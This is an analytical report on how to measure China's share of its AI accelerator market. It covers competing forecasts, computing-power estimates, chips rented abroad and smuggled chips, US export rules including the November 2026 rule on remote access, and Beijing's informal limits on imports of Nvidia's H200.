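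Changing the category can move the Chinese share even further in the other direction. The CNFOL article that gives 64% for all AI chips also forecasts 9.6% in 2026 for general-purpose GPUs alone, the kind Nvidia makes. That category excludes the Ascend chips and most other successful Chinese designs. On IDC's count, Chinese companies seem to have supplied about 270,000 of the 991,000 GPUs shipped in the first half, or 27%. The 9.6% may be lower because it measures revenue or comes from an older forecast.

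### How the same shipments give different shares

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose customers buy 100 accelerators of four types in a year. Prices are in thousands of dollars, and computing power is in arbitrary units.

| Type | Number sold | Price each | Computing power each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Chinese chip | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Cheap Chinese card | 20 | 4 | 1 |
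| Strong foreign chip | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| Cheap foreign card | 20 | 8 | 2 |

Chinese companies sold 70 of the 100 chips. They earned 64% of what customers spent ($830,000 of $1.29 million) and supplied 52% of the computing power (220 of 420 units). An analyst who counted only the strong chips would get a higher Chinese share on every measure.

| Chinese share of | All accelerators | Strong chips only |
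|---|---|---|
| Units | 70% | 83% |
| Revenue | 64% | 71% |
| Computing power | 52% | 56% |

All six numbers are correct, and any of them could be reported as China's share of its AI chip market. The highest comes from counting only units of powerful chips, which is probably close to what TrendForce does. The 70% corresponds to IDC's method, which counts units of every kind, and the survey of executives is closest to the 64%.

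Counting computing power instead of units doesn't always lower the Chinese share. If the ten strong foreign chips in the example were more like the H20, with a computing power of 2 instead of 16, the Chinese share of computing power would rise from 52% to 79%, above the 70% share of units. So nobody can convert IDC's 34% into a share of computing power without knowing whether its 678,000 Nvidia chips are mostly H20s, cheap cards or Blackwells.

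### What the second half of 2026 would have to bring

IDC's count for the first half makes a 90% Chinese share for the year almost impossible on its definitions. Even if AMD is left out and no foreign chips reached China after June, Nvidia's 678,000 chips from the first half would be 10% of the market only if the year's total were 6.78 million. Chinese companies would have to ship about 6.1 million of those. They shipped at most 1.3 million in the first half, so they would need to ship about 4.8 million in the second, nearly four times as many.

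Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to ship 4.8 million AI chips in all of 2027, by which time it expects more advanced manufacturing capacity and more Chinese-made HBM. They would have to ship that many in six months of 2026. An unnamed institution that 虎嗅网 cites puts SMIC's supply for Chinese AI chips at about 2.6 million in 2026, against demand for 4.2 million. Stocks of foreign-made dies could increase the supply, but not by several million.

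The share is also below 90% under less extreme assumptions. The scenarios below include about 45,000 chips from AMD and other foreign suppliers in the first half.

| Assumption for 2026 | Foreign chips in the second half | Chinese share for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese shipments match the 2.6 million estimate for SMIC | None | 78% |
| Chinese shipments grow 83% from IDC's 2025 count | None | 81% |
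| The total market grows 19%, as IDC projects | None | 85% |
| Chinese shipments grow 83% from IDC's 2025 count | As many as in the first half | 68% |

The most favourable result, 85%, requires Chinese companies to ship about 2.8 million chips in the second half, more than twice as many as in the first.

IDC does not seem to expect foreign chips to disappear. Radar Digital reports that IDC projects GPU shipments will fall only 9% for the whole year, after falling 26% in the first half. Nvidia and AMD alone shipped about 2.36 million GPUs in 2025, so a 9% fall leaves at least 2.15 million for 2026, of which at least 1.16 million would have to ship in the second half. Even if Chinese GPU makers doubled their first-half shipments to about 540,000, about 620,000 would still be foreign. On those assumptions, the Chinese share for the year would be at most about 72%.

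## The case that market share says little about China's computing power

TrendForce and IDC disagree about which chips to count, but both count chips sold in China. A third view is that no such count, however accurate, can show how much computing power Chinese companies have. These companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, which Chinese sales figures leave out, and use smuggled ones, which the figures may or may not include. Chinese chipmakers' share can also rise without them selling more chips, if fewer foreign chips arrive.

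Most of the people who make this case work on US export controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes renting chips through the cloud as a "path of least resistance" around the limits on chip exports. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that China can "access our tech through the cloud", according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. They were arguing for tighter controls, which gave them some reason to stress China's dependence on American chips, and were not discussing TrendForce's forecast. Most of the numbers come from Epoch AI.

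### How the share can rise while computing power falls

If the 2025 market is scaled to 100 chips, TrendForce's December forecast implied 112 Chinese chips and 48 foreign ones for 2026, and its August forecast implied 121 and 13. Suppose the average Chinese chip has half the computing power of the average foreign one. Counting each foreign chip as one unit of computing power, China would add 104 units under the December forecast and about 74 under the August one. The Chinese share would be 20 percentage points higher under the August forecast, but customers would get 29% less computing power.

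This result hardly depends on the assumption of one half. For the August forecast to imply more computing power for China than the December one, the average Chinese chip would have to be nearly four times as powerful as the average foreign chip. That is implausible because the missing foreign chips are mostly H200s.

A yearly share also leaves out chips customers already have, which stay in use for several years. On the same figures, foreign chips would make up 20% of combined purchases in 2025 and 2026, even if they made up only 10% in 2026.

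### How much computing power China and the United States have

Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk explains. China bought 1.5 million H20s, each equal to about 15% of an H100 by this measure. The total is only about 225,000 H100-equivalents, which understates the chips' usefulness for inference.

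Epoch AI's count of global AI computing power passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, or about 0.8 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Their share comes to nearly 11 million, about 14 times the Chinese figure.

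Epoch AI also found that China's share of the world's computing power had fallen over time. By TrendForce's count, the foreign share of China's AI server market nearly halved in 2025. This is probably the best evidence that Chinese chipmakers can gain market share at home while Chinese companies as a group fall behind the rest of the world in computing power.

The 5% figure is probably too low for all the computing power in China, because it covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought and leaves out Cambricon and the other Chinese makers. ChinaTalk published two estimates of the total, one based on the supply of chips and one on the demand for computing. The demand-side estimate was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly identical to the supply-side one, and the two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the demand-side analyst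 said the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Even if China had ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the five American companies had almost four times as much computing power. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 60% of ChinaTalk's figure, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the previous two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

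These comparisons count chips by owner, but the owner isn't always the user. OpenAI, for example, gets most of its computing power from other companies' data centres. Chinese companies can do the same, so they may be using some of the chips counted in the American total.

### Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data centre abroad from renting Nvidia chips to a Chinese company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS concluded that the controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014.

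The law was stricter about chips that Chinese companies own abroad. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. The requirement's status became unclear in May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Beijing criticised the guidance, though lawyers interviewed for Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) said it was more a clarification than a new restriction.

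It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries abroad received in the year between the two announcements. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance did not make data centres stop using the chips.

Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent are extremely rough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The post starts from Epoch AI's data, in which the main American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It then subtracts what American AI labs rent and estimates how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using.

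The upper figure is hard to believe because it would be more than half of those providers' computing power, and they also have their own products and many other customers to serve. The lower figure is more useful. It is about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for China, and none of the market shares in the previous two sections would include it. But the author's main conclusion was that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the amount. If the providers track it, they don't seem to share it with the public or the US government.

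### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Its *Geopolitics of AI* equates the median to roughly a third of the country's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million, which is below ChinaTalk's 2.8 million but well above the 0.8 million from the ownership data.

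Some of the evidence of smuggling comes from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000, or a sixth of the median estimate. The gap alone does not prove smuggling on that scale, because the two countries might classify the same goods differently and not every server contains AI chips.

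The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. At $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy about 400,000 H100-equivalents. A headline in The Information, a technology news outlet, refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to her.

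Megaspeed also shows why the estimates are hard to keep apart. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as rented computing power, but the same chip counts as smuggled if someone moves it to China. An analyst who follows Nvidia's sales would see only a sale to Singapore in both cases.

| Computing power | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies owned, end of 2025 | about 0.8 |
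| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 0.29 to 1.6, median 0.66 |
| All chips in China, implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | about 2.0 |
| All chips in China, from ChinaTalk | about 2.8 |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent from cloud providers | 0.67 to 9 |
| Chips that OpenAI used in 2025 | 1.7 |
| Chips that the five large American companies owned, end of 2025 | about 10.7 |

Smuggled and rented chips together would give Chinese companies about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, using the median estimate for smuggling and the lowest for renting. That would be between 38% and 50% of all the computing power they use, depending on whether the total for chips in China is 2.8 or 2.0 million. The calculation assumes that both totals include smuggled chips. It leaves out the Nvidia chips that China imported legally, so total dependence on foreign chips would be greater. These figures describe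 the chips in use around the start of 2026, and a 90% Chinese share of that year's sales would reduce the dependence only gradually.

### The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

In November 2026 the US government tried to stop China from renting AI chips in overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in such documents. According to the release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is very unusual, and a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen it happen before.

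The main provision regulates the supply of the chips, not the rental itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will decide on applications case by case, so it could approve some.

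If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator then needs the licence, even if it was not involved in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the rule still applies if a supplier builds the American chips into a foreign-made product. The rule covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, but not HBM on its own. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users.

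#### What counts as "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP, of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. So the threshold is about 760 H100s.

That is very little by the standards of AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once, which implies tens of thousands for each run. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips for experiments or for running a finished model, but it could not rent enough to train a leading one.

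Avoiding the threshold by splitting the work among many sites would also be difficult. Replacing 670,000 H100-equivalents would take nearly 900 data centres, each just below the limit. They would also have to operate separately, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites with network connections that let them share resources and balance work as a single unit. Separate sites would be useless for a large training run, though still good enough for inference.

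#### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers meet reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without this licence, though it would need one under the main provision to serve large Chinese customers there. A local company like Megaspeed isn't exempt.

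#### Fewer options for foundries

Another part of the rule affects Chinese chip designers directly. Under earlier rules, foundries and packaging companies have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. In an April notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described three ways to do so. The first involves designers that the Bureau has approved, the second approved packaging companies, and the third "authorized" designers that meet a set of criteria. The notice also moved a deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026 to give designers more time to apply for approval.

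The November rule reduces these options for designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Singapore and Malaysia are now among these countries, so a Chinese company would find it harder to order chips from TSMC through a design firm there. Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through other design firms, so this part of the rule could reduce the future supply of Chinese-branded chips.

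The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

#### When the rule took effect

The press release is dated 15 November, and the Bureau made the text public on 16 November. Under that text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November. The Associated Press reported instead that it "took effect immediately".

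Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies in the restricted group have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Johnson wrongly describes the 90 days as applying to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Chips already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions. The main provision covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in those countries. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau could still change it.

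### Whether the rule will push demand towards Chinese chips

A Chinese company that loses its rented Nvidia chips could look for a provider with a licence, rent below the threshold, buy smuggled chips, buy Chinese ones, or make do with less computing power. Buying Chinese chips is the obvious choice for a company that wants a large and legal supply. If Chinese chips average half the power of an H100, replacing 670,000 H100-equivalents would take about 1.3 million of them, about as many as Chinese companies shipped in the first half of 2026.

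But more demand doesn't increase the supply of chips. Bernstein already expected a shortage in 2026 and 2027, so the first effects would probably be higher prices and longer waits. If Chinese factories can't make more chips, the rule would leave Chinese companies with less computing power and hardly change the Chinese share.

The share could still rise if the licences for Malaysia and Singapore reduced smuggling. IDC counted 2.008 million chips of all kinds in the first half of 2026. If 100,000 fewer foreign chips had reached China in that period, the Chinese share would have been about 68% instead of 64%, with no more Chinese chips. Any such effect will come mostly in 2027, too late to make TrendForce's forecast more accurate.

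The exemption for recommender systems also weakens the push. Large internet companies run recommenders on a huge scale, and they could move more of that work to rented chips abroad and use their chips in China for language models. This would not break the rule, provided that the data centres can show what their customers are running.

#### Doubts about enforcement

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a sign that the United States was serious about loopholes that China had used for years. Whether the rule closes them depends on information the government mostly lacks. Before they ship the chips, suppliers have to find out who will use a data centre and who ultimately owns those users. A customer can hide its Chinese parent behind other companies, and the data centre's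 operator has a financial reason not to look too closely.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from a small news site, criticises the Bureau for not publishing its evidence against each of the five countries. It also questions how much new licences can achieve compared with better enforcement of existing ones. The Megaspeed case lends some support to this doubt. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Yet in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to protect relations with China. If so, the delay was political, and a new rule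 would not have prevented it.

The Bureau's legal authority is also open to dispute. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, US export controls do not clearly cover computing power that a customer rents remotely. The House has passed a bill that would give the Bureau authority over such rentals, but the Senate has not. For now, the rule relies on the Bureau's existing power over the export and transfer of chips, so it probably doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the Bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and data-centre owners with a lot of money at stake may well challenge them.

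### Why the home share still matters to Chinese chipmakers

The home share is still useful. For an investor in Chinese chipmakers, or a government that wants an independent chip industry in ten years, sales in China are a better guide than the total computing power available to Chinese companies. Huawei and Cambricon earn nothing when a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, while their sales in China fund the design of their next chips. Each large customer also has to adapt its code from CUDA, and the chipmaker learns from the faults the customer's engineers find. Foundries usually improve their yield by making more chips.

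Even for these purposes, the amount sold matters more than the share. A chipmaker pays its engineers out of revenue, and Bernstein forecasts that the value of Chinese supply will grow by about 19% in 2026, much less than the jump in market share suggests.

Market share also counts sales equally even when they give Chinese companies different kinds of experience. When Huawei sells an Ascend 910C with dies from TSMC, it gains revenue and a customer who adapts code to its software, but SMIC gains no experience in making the chip. Renting chips abroad also hurts Chinese chipmakers, because a company that trains its models on Nvidia chips there can keep its most demanding code on CUDA. If the November rule forces such companies to train at home, Huawei and its rivals could gain their most useful test customers just as those customers have less computing power.

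## Whether Washington and Beijing let foreign chips into China

To sell a powerful accelerator in China, an American company needs an export licence from the US government and permission from the Chinese government to bring the chip in. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that a US licence does not guarantee Chinese permission. TrendForce's forecast of nearly 90% depends on at least one of the two governments continuing to block such sales for most of 2026. Washington approved the H200 in December 2025, so it was left mostly to Beijing to block sales.

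### Washington's licences

President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and wrote on social media that 25% would go to the United States, according to ArcaMax. The government chose an import tariff to collect the money, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China first enter the United States, where they incur the 25% tariff.

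The rules followed on 13 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had in effect presumed that it would refuse applications for chips this strong, would now consider each one individually. The change covered the H200 and similar chips, including AMD's MI325X. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The Chinese buyer had to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely and, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported, screen its own customers.

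The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. By May, about ten Chinese companies had approvals.

On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of AI chip sales to China, released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers.

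| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |

The video company Kuaishou has approval for another 75,000, apparently also from AMD. Together these entries cover 572,000 chips, about two thirds of the total.

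AMD's licences for ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi alone cover 225,000 chips, more than the roughly 160,000 AMD accelerators that IDC counted in China in all of 2025. AMD's sales have been much smaller than its licences would allow. The company said in February 2026 that it had sold about $390 million worth of the MI308, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in the last quarter of 2025, and that it expected to sell only about $100 million worth in the next quarter.

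The BIS tables from 11 May list all of these approvals as "Approved, not shipped." They show what Washington was willing to allow in the spring but, as EconoTimes notes, not whether any of the chips shipped later.

Some members of Congress thought Washington was allowing far too much. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War lists as Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. In January the committee had voted 42–2 to advance the AI Overwatch Act, a bill by Mast that would require licences for such chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would also give Congress a veto over exports of the stronger chips, according to Tom's Hardware. It would exempt Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 from the licence requirement unless the US government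 has blacklisted the buyer. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap the president.

### Beijing's refusals and the first deliveries

The licences made almost no difference in the first half of 2026. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that companies had made very few shipments of "H200s and equivalents" under their licences, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). "Equivalents" presumably includes the MI325X, so AMD seems to have done no better. Li (2026) reported the next day that the number of licensed buyers was still growing but deliveries remained negligible, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

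The main obstacle was China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which has to approve each purchase and approved hardly any. But according to The Information, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

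The first substantial deliveries became public just after TrendForce published its forecast on 10 August. On 19 August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relayed a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". Some of those chips had probably arrived before the forecast. TrendForce had called deliveries highly uncertain, and about 20,000 chips in a market of millions did not disprove that assessment.

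The Financial Times put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 in the May records, so BIS may have enlarged some licences over the summer. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, and regulators pointed them towards Hong Kong. But Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, plus more for the servers and cooling.

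By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. One person said that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and three people said that small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### How many chips Nvidia sold

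Nvidia reported on 17 November that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not say how many chips this was, so estimating the number requires a price per chip.

Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers around $27,000 for an H200. Mainland resale prices are much higher. By late October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A Chinese university's tender that month listed two cards at 437,350 yuan each. The table converts these prices at about 6.5 yuan to the dollar.

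| Price used | Dollars per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's planned price | 27,000 | 89,000 |
| Mainland server price in late 2025, divided by eight | 38,000 | 63,000 |
| University tender, October 2026 | 67,000 | 36,000 |
| Mainland server price, October 2026, divided by eight | 115,000 | 21,000 |

The last two rows are almost certainly too low because the prices they use include resellers' profits in a market with a severe shortage, and the server prices also pay for the rest of the machine. Nvidia probably sold between 60,000 and 90,000 chips. If it raised its planned price by a quarter to cover the tariff, it would have sold about 71,000.

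Sales of this size fit the reports of about 10,000 chips each for several companies if there were six to nine companies, or if some of the chips stayed in Hong Kong. Most of the Hong Kong stock probably still belonged to Nvidia. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia recorded from these sales for the quarter, and its earlier licensed sales were tiny. This agrees with the Tom's Hardware report in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s made largely for Chinese customers.

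### What the H200 does to the Chinese share

IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators in 2025. If that number grew by 83%, as TrendForce forecast for high-end chips, it would reach about 3.02 million in 2026. If those made up 90% of the market, the other 10% would be about 335,000 foreign chips. The H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter would account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of that 10%.

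TrendForce has not published how many H200s it expected, so its 10% may already include some or all of these. The next table assumes it includes none and adds every H200 to the 335,000.

| Additional foreign chips in 2026 | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 89,000, the high estimate for Nvidia's quarter | 88% |
| 200,000, the reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals | 85% |
| 600,000, the stock in Hong Kong | 76% |
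| 879,000, the chips that Washington approved by May | 71% |

Even under the least favourable assumption, actual sales lower the Chinese share by only about two percentage points. If Beijing had admitted the chips waiting in Hong Kong, the forecast would have been badly wrong. The calculation combines IDC's count with TrendForce's growth rate. The two firms count different chips, but the differences between the rows are too large for that to change the conclusion.

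The effect is similar on IDC's broader definition. The most favourable of the earlier scenarios, in which no foreign chips arrived after June, gave a Chinese share of 85% for the year. Adding 89,000 H200s while keeping the market the same size lowers that share to 83%.

### The end of the sales

The $2.4 billion quarter was also the last for which Nvidia planned licensed H200 sales to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products there and that its revenue forecast included no such sales. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

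Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as Nvidia choosing to give up a business that Jensen Huang had spent years defending. The timing gives that some support. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences, had resigned the week before, and on the day of the call Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also describes closer scrutiny of the company's China sales after Huang left. The US rule on remote access had come out only a day earlier, and it made chips in Hong Kong harder for Chinese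 customers to use.

But Nvidia had little left to give up, because Beijing was already refusing most deliveries. Nvidia also had some 600,000 unsold chips in a warehouse, which would give any management good reason to leave them out of its forecast. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia stopped expecting Beijing to change its mind, and that the political trouble in Washington made waiting less attractive. Neither government had publicly reversed its position by early December 2026. US licensing policy still allowed H200 exports in principle, and Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale.

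The reason makes little difference to TrendForce's forecast. TrendForce was right to doubt the H200 deliveries, since no licensed shipments are planned for the rest of the year and the official total for 2026 will probably stay below 100,000.

### Cheaper Nvidia cards

Nvidia also has a weaker graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, that complies with US export rules. As of October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). That is about $11,700 a card. The three companies ordered more cards than the total number of accelerators Nvidia shipped to China in 2025, by IDC's count.

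Few of these cards will arrive in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. In early November, Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put the orders at 6 million cards and $70 billion, but forecast that only tens of thousands would reach customers by early 2027 because Nvidia lacked the capacity to make more. Radar Digital is a weak source, though its figures imply the same price per card as Stan's.

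If the orders really doubled in about two weeks, they are a poor measure of demand, because companies that expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order more than they need. Still, the three companies clearly want Nvidia hardware, even a weakened version, and would buy far more of it than they can get.

The card, like the RTX Pro 5000, probably falls outside TrendForce's high-end category, so large deliveries in 2027 would widen the gap between TrendForce's figures and IDC's. Beijing could also intervene against the card, as it did against the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025.

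### What Beijing has published and what the press has reported

Washington publishes its export rules. Most of China's restrictions on foreign chips are known only from journalists' sources.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking semiconductor shipments at major ports, at first mainly for Nvidia chips that the government had told companies not to buy. In January 2026, the same week BIS issued its new rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let H200s in. Officials also told technology companies to buy the chip only when necessary.

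Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had also required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. A month later, the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to the list of approved products that guides purchases by government bodies and state-owned companies.

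| Measure | Date | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions to Nvidia about the H20 | July 2025 | The internet regulator announced it |
| Advice to companies to avoid the H20 | August 2025 | Press reports |
| Finding that Nvidia broke antitrust terms | September 2025 | The market regulator announced it |
| Customs checks for Nvidia chips | October 2025 | Press reports |
| Only Chinese chips in new state-funded data centres | November 2025 | Press reports |
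| Chinese AI chips on the state procurement list | December 2025 | Press reports |
| Instruction to customs to stop the H200 | January 2026 | Press reports |
| Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases | 2026 | Press reports |
| Data-centre plan worth about $294 billion, at least 80% Chinese core technology | 2026 | Press reports |

Neither of the two announced measures bans foreign chips. Restrictions that directly stop customers from buying or importing them are known only from press reports, most of them based on unnamed sources. The reports are credible because different news organisations describe the same policy and Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with it, but nobody outside the government can read the exact terms.

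Unpublished guidance is also easy to change. Beijing can admit 10,000 chips for one company and refuse another without amending a law, and it can tighten or loosen the policy during trade talks with Washington. Forecasts of foreign sales are therefore less reliable than forecasts of how many chips a factory will make. TrendForce got the H200 wrong in December 2025 and right in August 2026, and both results depended mostly on decisions Chinese officials had not announced.

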